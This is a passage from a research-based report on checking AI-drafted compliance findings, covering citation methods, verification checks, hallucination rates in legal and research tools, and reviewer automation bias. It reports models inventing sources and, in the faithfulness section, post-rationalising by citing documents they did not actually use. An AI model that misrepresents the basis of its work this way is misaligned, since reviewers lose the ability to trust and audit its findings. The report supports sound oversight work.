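INL's model cites its sources as it writes. In post-hoc citation, a model writes the text first, and a separate step then looks for sources to attach. This method can add links to existing documents, including those written by people. However, *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) warns that the second step may find a plausible source for an unsupported claim. A reviewer can use a link added this way to check a claim, but it isn't evidence of which sources the writer used.

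*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citations written alongside the text with citations added afterwards (post-hoc), mostly using Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Human reviewers judged that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the generation-time answers. Citations that were invented or pointed outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of the post-hoc answers and 41% of the generation-time answers. On a fact-checking dataset, the most advanced post-hoc method included 74% of the correct citations, compared with 27% for its generation-time counterpart, but 83% of the citations it gave were correct, compared with 100%. Post-hoc citation may therefore leave fewer claims without a link but add more wrong links.

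Finding the exact passage is harder than finding the right document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked small models to name a document and quote the words that supported each claim. The models often misquoted by a few words, so one version of the system replaced each inexact quotation with the closest match in the named document. The study measured success with F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with recall (the share of the correct items found).

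On one set of general-knowledge questions, this correction raised Qwen3-8B's F1 for exact passages from 12.8 to 61.9, while its F1 for documents was 81.0. On biomedical questions, the passage score rose from 6.2 to only 24.2, and it fell for another model, Gemma-3-12B. Citations in the biomedical tests were also biased towards material near the start, with 81.8% pointing to the first two of five documents. If the order of search results has a similar effect on compliance drafts, many findings could omit the same later document.

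### Binding each claim to a rule

Ju and Lee's system, RefWalk, makes the model fill in a form that lists each rule's identifier, followed by the claims that depend on that rule. Every claim has to go under a rule, so the model can't write a paragraph and add a list of sources at the end. For F-1, the form might have one entry for R-17 and another for clause 6.2 of standard S-40.

Compliance questions often depend on several linked rules. A law may leave the conditions to be set by a decree, which leaves the spending limits to an official notice. RefWalk follows these cross-references through a graph built from standard legal phrases. For example, the phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" creates a link from the law to the decree.

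The test used 12 Korean documents and 231 questions that a language model had expanded from 56 official questions and answers. With the model Qwen3.6-35B, the form raised citation precision from 57.0% to 68.0% but lowered recall from 56.3% to 53.6%. Ju and Lee accept the lower recall because they consider a false legal citation more dangerous than a missing one. For a coverage check, however, a missing rule may be the more serious error.

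The search was a major limitation because the form can't link a claim to a rule that the search didn't find. The search placed all the relevant rules in its top ten results for 45.9% of questions, and for only 10.5% of the hardest group.

This method lets readers trace the legal basis of a claim, but tracing the facts requires another kind of link. The form for F-1 could correctly cite R-17 and clause 6.2 without showing that 750 came from the wrong column of table 5-3.

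### Turning rules into executable checks

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate regulations into computer code. The code for each provision includes conditions for whether the provision applies and whether the organisation complies, along with any effects on other provisions, such as an exception. A second model call scores the code and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds by default. The same code can then be reused for every case.

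A model applies the code by answering a checklist about the facts. The system breaks each item into questions about who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. Each answer is true or false, or "none" if the record doesn't contain the fact.

In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 but published the details only in October 2021. A language model reasoning in ordinary prose classified the agency as compliant because it had disclosed the information. Code-as-Auditor checked separately whether the disclosure was on time and found a violation.

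For R-17, the code could check that the highest temperature in the procedures does not exceed the top of the operating range. If those values were 750 and 700, it would return "not met", and a reviewer could see both values and the comparison. But if the model took the second value from the safety-limit column, the code would compare 750 with 750 and return "met". The inputs therefore still need evidence links, even though the calculation is repeatable.

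Kim and colleagues measured how well the system identified the provisions that each case violated. Its F1 score was 90.7 for the EU AI Act, 61.2 for the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and 55.3 for Korea's privacy law, which has the most cross-references and conditions of the three. The next-best methods scored 87.6, 57.8 and 43.0. On the Korean law, the system found 80% of the violations, but its F1 score implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations it reported were wrong. GPT-5 wrote the code for these tests, but a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the checklists, so using a stronger model for the checklists might reduce the errors.

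The correction rounds check that the code is complete and consistent, but according to the paper, they don't certify that it preserves the meaning of the law. A mistranslated rule, like a mistake in a skill module, would affect every case that uses it, but the team could fix the code once and rerun those cases.

The "none" answers need care because Code-as-Auditor treats an unproven condition as no violation. That suits a regulator that has to prove wrongdoing, but in nuclear licensing the applicant has to demonstrate safety, so missing evidence should count against a finding of "met". A "none" answer also doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the record or the model failed to find it. Reviewers can use the list of "none" answers, like INL's gap markers, to see which facts to look for.

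## Testing whether the cited source supports the finding

A finding may link to a passage that does not support it. To test the link, a reviewer has to check that the source exists, that its wording matches the quotation and that it supports the whole finding.

### How a link can fail

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A finding cites clause 6.9 of standard S-40, but section 6 ends at clause 6.5. |
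| The quotation differs from the source | The training plan has the words "operators should retrain every year", but the finding quotes "shall". |
| The passage is off the point | A finding about the backup temperature sensors cites a test of the pressure sensors. |
| The passage supports only part of the finding | The finding is that alarms sound for high temperature and high pressure, but the cited test covered only temperature. |
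| An exception elsewhere reverses the finding | The finding cites clause 4.1, which allows an inspection every two years, but clause 9.3 requires a yearly one for gas-cooled reactors. |
| A newer edition has replaced the source | The finding cites the second edition of S-40, but the licence now requires the third, which has a stricter limit. |

Reviewers can easily miss exceptions and newer editions because the wording of the cited passage matches the finding. The incorrect draft of F-1 is almost as hard to catch, because the cell it cites contains 750 °C but is in the wrong column.

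### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later studies still use. Applied to findings, citation recall is the share of findings that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their finding. (Recall has a different meaning when people test a search, where it is the share of relevant passages that the search found.)

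A citation that supports only part of a finding can still count towards precision. For example, if a finding covers both temperature and pressure and has one citation for each, both count because together they support the whole finding. A partial citation does not count if the citations together leave part of the finding unsupported, or if another citation already supports all of it.

Here is an invented report with ten findings and twelve citations:

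| Finding | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | One each, with full support | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Two, each supporting half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 6 | One with full support, one off the point | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 7 | One with full support, one with partial support | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 8 | One with partial support | No | 0 of 1 |
| 9 | One to a document that does not exist | No | 0 of 1 |
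| 10 | None | No | None |

citation recall = supported findings / all findings = 7 / 10 = 70%

citation precision = citations that count / all citations = 8 / 12 = 67%

A tool could raise its recall by attaching every document in the file to every finding, but its precision would fall sharply and reviewers would waste time on useless links. Neither measure accounts for the severity of a finding, so a bad link for a coolant limit lowers the score no more than a bad link for a training date. A report could also score 100% on both measures while leaving out a requirement.

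In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge answers from four generative search engines. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest check is whether the cited source exists. A compliance tool usually works from a fixed set of documents, so software can look up each cited document and clause in a registry. The lookup can also identify superseded editions if someone keeps the registry up to date. It can't detect an altered quotation or a real document that is irrelevant to the finding.

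*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the URLs that ten models and research agents cited from the open web. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, since they led nowhere and the Internet Archive had no copy. The researchers then gave three models a small program for checking URLs. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of URLs, often because a site blocked automated visits.

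Newer models don't always invent fewer sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the case citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that gaps in the legal database used for checking also change the reported rate, because real sources missing from the database are counted as invented.

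The next check compares the quotation with the stored text. Ordinary software can find a single changed word, although it needs some tolerance for line breaks and scanning errors. Too much tolerance could make it overlook a missing "not". This check can't detect when an accurate quotation doesn't support the finding, as in F-1, which quotes "750 °C" exactly.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested whether models could check citations in 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real legal briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Its overall recall of 84.4% and F1 score of 55.0 imply a precision of about 41%, so the researchers counted most of the citations it flagged as sound. Some failures occurred because the model couldn't get the cases or their page numbers.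 A compliance team that keeps its source documents can avoid that problem and check exact quotations with ordinary text comparison.

A third check is whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim has to be true whenever the passage is true. An entailment model takes both as input and classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. This is a much stricter test than INL's 0.30 similarity cutoff.

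In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and web sources, many with planted errors. One claim described the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum but cited a textbook page on the subject that defines it as an infinite one. The judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 65 to 75 out of 100. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and cheaper models were competitive with expensive ones.

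Models with similar F1 scores made different mistakes, with some accepting more bad citations and others rejecting more good ones. In compliance work, accepting a bad citation is usually worse, because a person can restore one that the software wrongly rejects. A team choosing a model to judge citations should look at its false positive rate, the share of bad citations it accepts, as well as its F1 score.

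An entailment model checks a finding only against the text it receives. If it gets the cell "750 °C" without the column heading, it may classify F-1 as supported. Even the full table won't include an exception stated in another document or show that a newer edition exists. Software can supply some of this context by following cross-references, as RefWalk does for Korean regulations.

The most expensive check is to have an expert open the source and decide whether it supports the finding. Experts can recognise exceptions and outdated rules that the passage doesn't mention, but they may also miss them, and they don't always agree. In *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), a Stanford study of legal research tools, a fourth assessor independently relabelled 48 answers and matched the original labels 85.4% of the time. Because automated checks are evaluated against human labels,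 this disagreement also makes their accuracy hard to measure precisely.

### Rates in legal research, AI reports and banking

Stanford researchers asked three commercial tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. All three tools used retrieval-augmented generation, and one company had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

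Many of the bad answers cited real cases, so checking only that the cited case exists would not catch them. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided. In one answer, it presented a policy that the defendant, a games company, had announced as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it.

Westlaw's tool also repeated points from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software removed citations to overruled cases after the model had written the text. This would leave the false statement in place and remove the reader's best clue that it was false. A compliance tool that blocks links to superseded standards also needs to flag the statements that relied on them.

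These products have changed since 2024, so those rates describe older versions, but courts are still dealing with the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count depends on how many people use AI and how often someone notices an error, so it isn't an error rate. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

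Studies have also found that AI research reports often cite real sources that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported the claims in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest of these 11, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

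Support scores fell as the models did more research. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble combining so much information.

The scoring was strict, which may make the results look worse. A model judged the claims and marked any uncertain case as unsupported. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the writer may not have meant it to cover. The study covered only web research, so a compliance tool with a small set of controlled documents may do better.

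*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such errors begin in three open-source research systems, each of which uses several AI agents to search, take notes and write. Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages had errors, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries that combined all the pages from a search.

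AI-Q's main agent, which assembles the final report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Citation recall rose by about five percentage points after the main agent was told to avoid uncited information and given extracts from the sources instead of notes. The automatic method for classifying errors agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the results support designing compliance tools to pass the original wording and a link to the source through every step.

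The closest of these studies to everyday compliance work concerns money laundering. Banks use software to flag suspicious transactions, and analysts decide whether to dismiss each alert, monitor the customer or escalate the case. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested models that made this decision and cited evidence for it:

| System | Citation validity | Evidence support | Numerical inconsistency |
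|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| With retrieval | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the retrieved evidence. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention. An evidence support score of 0.88 means that about one sentence in eight mentions a name or figure that its cited evidence doesn't contain. This measure is weaker than entailment, since F-1 would pass just because table 5-3 contains 750.

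The large improvement with retrieval is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because the definition of validity refers to retrieved evidence, which the first system doesn't have. The researchers partly credit the final score of 0.98 to a verifier that rejects invented citations and conflicting figures, but they describe a set-up in which the verifier runs on all three systems. The last system adds counterfactual checks, which change or remove evidence and run the model again. The tests also used synthetic transactions and alerts, so a real bank might get different results.

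### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the finding, and faithful if the model also used that source to reach the finding. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

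A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Suppose a model has learned that reactors of a certain type usually run at up to 700 °C. If it writes that figure from memory and cites table 5-3, which happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the model did not take the figure from the table.

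To look for this behaviour, the researchers had Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from each answer into a different document and ran the model again. The added words didn't justify citing the altered document. But when the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was a relevant document that the first answer hadn't cited, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

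Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

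Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked, by measuring how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. After subtracting that rate, they found that planting the words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 3% on a set that used other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly did no better.

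These experiments show that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words, even if the evidence behind the answer came from elsewhere. They don't prove that the original citations were unfaithful. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the documents. Both studies also used short factual questions and models that are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current compliance tools.

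Faithfulness matters little to an auditor who only wants to know whether a finding is true. If table 5-3 is the right source and supports the figure of 700 °C, the finding is sound regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Faithfulness matters when the auditor draws conclusions about findings that nobody has checked. Suppose the auditor checks 20 of 400 links and all 20 are correct. If the model reads the tables, that is some evidence that the other 380 are correct too. If it relies on a typical value from training, it may do well until it reaches a plant with an unusual limit, then write 700 °C when the table gives 680 °C. Faithfulness also matters when someone uses the links to identify every finding that depends on a faulty table, because the links may omit sources that influenced the model.

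An auditor can test this by changing the evidence. Wallat and colleagues point out that a faithful model should change its answer or rely on something else if someone alters the relevant information in a source. The auditor could replace 700 with 680 in a copy of table 5-3 and run the model again. If it still writes 700 and cites the table, the citation is not faithful. In a similar test, Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of evidence and checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its reasoning or decision. The system with retrieval scored 0.57, and the one with counterfactual checks scored 0.76.

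### Links as model outputs

A model that invents a finding can also invent a link to support it, and numerous citations may make the invented finding more convincing.

People can check a finding's link to its source without trusting the model that wrote the link. Looking up the document and comparing the quotation require no language model, and a reviewer can then open the passage and read it. Without a link, the reviewer would have to search the whole file.

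A second model used to judge support may make the same mistakes as the first, but fixed rules can limit which of its verdicts the software accepts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system in which a program accepts "supported" only if the judge has identified a supporting passage with a confidence of at least 0.6 and reported that the evidence covers the whole claim. If the judge finds both supporting and contradicting passages, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". These rules catch verdicts that are inconsistent with the judge's own findings, but they can't detect errors in those findings, such as a misread table reported with high confidence.

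Checking the links also can't reveal evidence that the model left out, such as the "operating range" cell that the reviewer added to F-1 as L-5. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) makes this point about any check that examines only a finished answer. Chen and Fleming asked models several times, in different words, to list all the components of a certain kind in a technical document, then combined the lists. Going from one request to four raised the share of components found from 65.6% to 92.1%. The combined lists also contained wrong items, which a separate round of checks had to remove. A compliance team could use the same approach to search for passages that contradict a finding, as well as testing the passages the finding cites.

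## How reviewers use source links

A link points to the passage behind a finding, but the reviewer still has to open the link and read the passage. Research in medicine and aviation shows how people treat automated advice in general. Newer experiments test citations directly, mostly with members of the public rather than compliance staff.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make errors of commission when they accept a machine's mistake even though other evidence contradicts it.

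A reviewer who approves the first draft of F-1 without noticing the column heading makes an error of commission. The reviewer would make an error of omission if the tool wrote nothing about the yearly sensor test in R-18 and the reviewer assumed all was well. Links help more with errors of commission, because a missing finding has no link to open.

Stein cites a systematic review that found automation bias in many fields, even among people who knew that the system was imperfect. In one set of cockpit simulations, pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but shut it down when they received one. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart tracings fell from 57% to 48% when they used software that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, but they make both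 kinds of error too.

People also check less as a system proves reliable, a pattern known as learned carelessness. Suppose 95% of a tool's findings are correct and its errors are independent. A reviewer who carefully checks 20 findings has a 36% chance of finding no errors. At 99% accuracy, the chance of finding no errors in 100 checks is 37%. Each check then seems less worthwhile, and the reviewer may have stopped expecting errors by the time the next one appears.

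Nuclear review takes months or years, so reviewers rarely have to decide in seconds the way pilots do, and several people may examine the same document. Stein argues that the slow pace also gives habits time to form, and that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

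### A medical trial of misleading AI

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA that measured the effects of good and bad AI advice. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received them without.

Each clinician saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, as HealthDay News (2023) reports, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the likely cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline. Some of the AI predictions in the other cases came from models that were systematically biased. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points from the baseline:

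| AI predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Stein gives these figures, and pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) confirms that the 4.4-point gain came with explanations. The difference between the two biased conditions was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly showed the biased AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

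AI can raise clinicians' average accuracy and still mislead them when its predictions are biased. If the effects of AI predictions without explanations held for any mix of cases, overall accuracy would rise as long as fewer than about one prediction in five was biased.

The image explanations showed which features had influenced the model, but clinicians still had to work out whether those features were medically relevant. An evidence link takes the reviewer to a document that can settle whether a finding is correct. For example, a reviewer who opens table 5-3 can see that 750 is in the safety-limit column without knowing how the model works. Links may therefore help more than the explanations did, and the 11.3-point drop does not predict how links will affect document review.

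People who are shown a sign of error won't necessarily act on it, and that more general lesson probably carries over. The study can't show how reviewers behave after months with a tool, because each clinician judged only a few cases.

### How often people open sources

People searching the web rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with citations. They clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to those results pages. The researchers recorded the summaries the following month and counted at most three sources for each, so they may have missed some clicks. Unlike reviewers, these people were looking for everyday information and did not have to sign off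 on the answer.

People check citations more often in experiments, but still rarely. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in its answers. Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. This count is generous because it includes hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

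He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. The instructions asked for credible and accurate information, but most participants never opened a source. Over a conversation of at least four questions, they averaged between 0.32 and 0.85 clicks on sources, depending on the layout.

People who use the answers in their work may behave differently. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Asta, a research assistant that writes literature reports with citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with the supporting excerpt. Users clicked citations at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first, so they checked more as they gained early experience with the tool.

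That increase is relative, so most citations could still go unopened, and four queries are too few to show whether users become careless with experience. In Asta's other tool, which lists papers with short summaries, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the summaries already gave users enough context. A compliance tool that puts a convincing summary beside each link could likewise lead reviewers to open the sources less often.

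### Whether citations make wrong answers more convincing

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 4,927 US adults saw AI search answers either with or without references. References raised trust, and broken or invented ones raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine topics, including inflation policy. Participants who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results.

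The invalid references accompanied ordinary search answers, and changing the links did not make those answers false. The experiment therefore shows that invalid references can raise trust, but not how often they lead people to accept false statements.

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Citation quality had some effect, since people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations came at random from other participants' questions. Few participants checked the citations, but those who checked random ones rated the answers at 7.55 out of 10 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking seems to have removed the trust that random citations added.

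*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, although people relied less on a wrong answer when they noticed that its explanation was inconsistent. Links can therefore improve judgments in some settings, but a compliance team would have to test whether they help its own reviewers.

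### Layout and highlighting

A tool can make sources easier to see without getting people to read them. In He and Liu's experiment, participants hovered over sources about 24 to 27 times when a footer or sidebar always showed full source cards, compared with about 4 to 5 times when the details were hidden until requested. Some of the extra hovering may have been the mouse passing over the cards, and participants did not click more. The sidebar also made participants agree more with claims about their topic, so visible sources can persuade people who never open them.

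A sidebar may help people check while they write. In *Seeing to Think* (2026), participants moved from writing back to exploring in 8.0% of recorded steps with a sidebar and 6.2% with a collapsible list, but they rated the sidebar as less useful overall.

Highlighting the exact words that support an answer speeds up checking, but it can also make people miss errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, and the others saw the same answers without highlights.

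| Result | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correct | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on real datasets, where most answers are right, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure for compliance work. If a tool wrote 1,000 findings, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers performed like these students, highlights would save about four hours and reduce the correct findings rejected from about 201 to 147. But the wrong findings accepted would rise from about 14 to 23.

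The exact numbers may not apply to evidence links, because the highlights pointed to the question on the same screen rather than to a separate document, and results varied widely between students. But the same thing could happen with F-1, where highlighting "750 °C" in both the procedures and table 5-3 would draw attention to the match and away from the column heading. A safer design would highlight the heading as well.

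The order of the evidence can also help. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a fixed set of sentences chosen by a model with a ranked list that people read one sentence at a time until they could decide. People judged more accurately and read less with the ranked list. They read 2.48 sentences on average, when 1.88 would have been enough. The fixed sets often left out something people needed to reach a verdict.

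### Stein's controls

Besides traceability, Stein recommends several controls on how people review AI output. The evidence for these controls comes mainly from other fields, because there is little direct evidence from nuclear review.

For findings that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer should form a judgment before seeing the AI's conclusion. Stein would not require this for every finding, because it takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a survey in which doctors first record whether they see a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, then see the AI's annotation and answer a question about further scans. Compliance software could likewise hide the AI's finding until the reviewer has entered "met" or "not met". It should probably hide the AI's links too, because they could steer the reviewer away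 from evidence the AI left out.

A named person should also be responsible for each judgment. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but following a procedure did not give the same protection. A signature box may therefore do little unless reviewers must also record what they examined and why they agreed. They also need to be free to disagree with the AI without being penalised for delaying the work.

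Reviewers should regularly do some work without AI to keep the skills they need to recognise its mistakes. The equivalent in aviation is training with deliberate automation failures. This training reduces automation bias more than warning people that failures are possible does, but it does not eliminate it.

Stein also wants tools to display their uncertainty prominently, but Li and Aral's results suggest some caution about how to do this. When Li and Aral coloured text by the AI's confidence, people trusted the answers less, even when some passages were marked as high-confidence. They also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. A colour may make reviewers wary without giving them anything to check. Stein's proposal also includes showing the assumptions behind a conclusion and how close a value is to its limit, which a reviewer can look up.

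Organisations should monitor how often reviewers accept, change or dispute AI findings. These rates are hard to interpret on their own. If reviewers change fewer findings each month, the tool may be improving or the reviewers may be getting careless. To tell which, the organisation needs to check whether reviewers catch findings it already knows are wrong.

### Measuring detection with inserted errors

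Stein recommends periodic blind tests that measure how many deliberately inserted errors reviewers catch, but gives no detection rates from nuclear review. In a hypothetical test, a team inserts 20 errors into a copy of a draft. If the reviewers catch 14 without knowing which findings were altered, their detection rate is 70%.

estimated detection rate = 14 / 20 = 70%

With only 20 errors, luck has a large effect on this figure. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

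(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.70, *n* is the 20 inserted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from about one in seven of these errors to about half. With 200 inserted errors and 140 found, the interval would narrow to 63%–76%.

The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers found 35 genuine errors in the same draft. At a detection rate of 70%, the draft originally contained about 50, so about 15 are left. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of 6 to 38 remaining errors.

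This estimate assumes that the inserted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose reviewers caught all ten altered figures but only four of ten missing exceptions. The overall rate is still 70%, but it would greatly overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in a draft whose real errors are mostly missing exceptions. Teams can make the test more realistic by basing the inserted errors on mistakes the tool has actually made, and should report results by error type.

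Stein suggests that a falling detection rate could be an early sign of automation bias, but a small test can detect only a large fall. If the reviewers caught 11 of 20 errors six months later, the drop from 70% to 55% could easily be due to chance. The team would need larger tests, or combined results from several small ones, before concluding that its reviewers had become less careful.

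## Why reviewing findings one at a time misses shared errors

The hypothetical test with inserted errors suggested that about 15 real errors were left in the draft. If these errors are unrelated, a reviewer has to find each one separately. If they all come from one misread table, a reviewer who catches one could find the other 14, but only by asking what caused the error as well as correcting it.

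### Causes that findings can share

| Shared cause | Invented example | Findings it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A superseded standard | The tool applies the second edition of S-40, but the licence requires the third | Those that depend on a clause the third edition changed |
| A misread scanned table | The scanning software reads a flow rate of 1.5 as 15 | Those that use the figure, including any calculation based on it |
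| A wrong source document | Somebody loads the design report of a sister plant | Those about any feature in which the two plants differ |
| A faulty instruction | A skill module tells the model to ignore footnotes | Those in every section the module governs |
| A search index missing a volume | The index holds volumes 1, 2 and 4 of the maintenance records | Those that report no evidence for something recorded in volume 3 |
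| A habit of the model | The model confuses "biennial" with "biannual" | Those that depend on either word, anywhere in the file |

Some of these causes can affect more than one project. A faulty template, for instance, could put the same wrong sentence into security reports for many companies.

Some experimental evidence suggests that instructions can link a model's errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. It found none when one model answered each question independently, but groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Compliance tools usually reuse their instructions across many findings, so this result is a reason to suspect the instructions when several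 findings are wrong together. It doesn't rule out the model's own tendencies as a cause, because a test of what varies between runs would probably miss a mistake the model makes in every run.

Different models can also tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since each question has only a few wrong options. But a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

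### The beta factor and its limits

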